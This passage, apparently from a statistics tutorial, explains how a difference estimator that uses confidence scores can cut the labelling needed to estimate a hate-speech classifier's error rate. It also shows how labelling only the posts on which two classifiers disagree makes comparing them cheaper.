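Survey statisticians call this a difference estimator. It is correct on average no matter how bad the confidence scores are. Suppose 7% of all new posts fall below the threshold, and a labelled sample of 200 contains 14 such posts and 74 errors. The corrected estimate of the error rate is 7% + (74 − 14)/200 = 37%.

If the classifier's confidence tends to be low where it makes errors, the correction also saves labels. Suppose the true error rate is 22%, 22% of posts fall below the confidence threshold, and those posts contain four fifths of the errors. With 200 labelled posts, the margin of error is then about 4.1 percentage points, compared with 5.7 for counting errors in the sample. Reaching 4.1 points without the confidence scores would take almost 400 labels. If low confidence has little to do with error, as in the keyword example,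 the team gains nothing from the correction and may do slightly worse than by counting errors.

These calculations are for overall error. When hate speech is rare, a few hundred random posts contain too little of it to measure recall, so the team would need the weighted sampling described earlier.

Choosing between two classifiers takes even fewer labels, because only the posts on which they disagree affect the difference in accuracy. Suppose they disagree on 8% of new posts. The team labels a random sample of 200 of these posts and finds that classifier A is right on 120 and B on 80. A's accuracy on all new posts is then higher by 8% × (0.6 − 0.4) = 1.6 points, with a margin of error of about 1.1 points. A random sample of all new posts would need to include about 2,500 posts to contain 200 disagreements.
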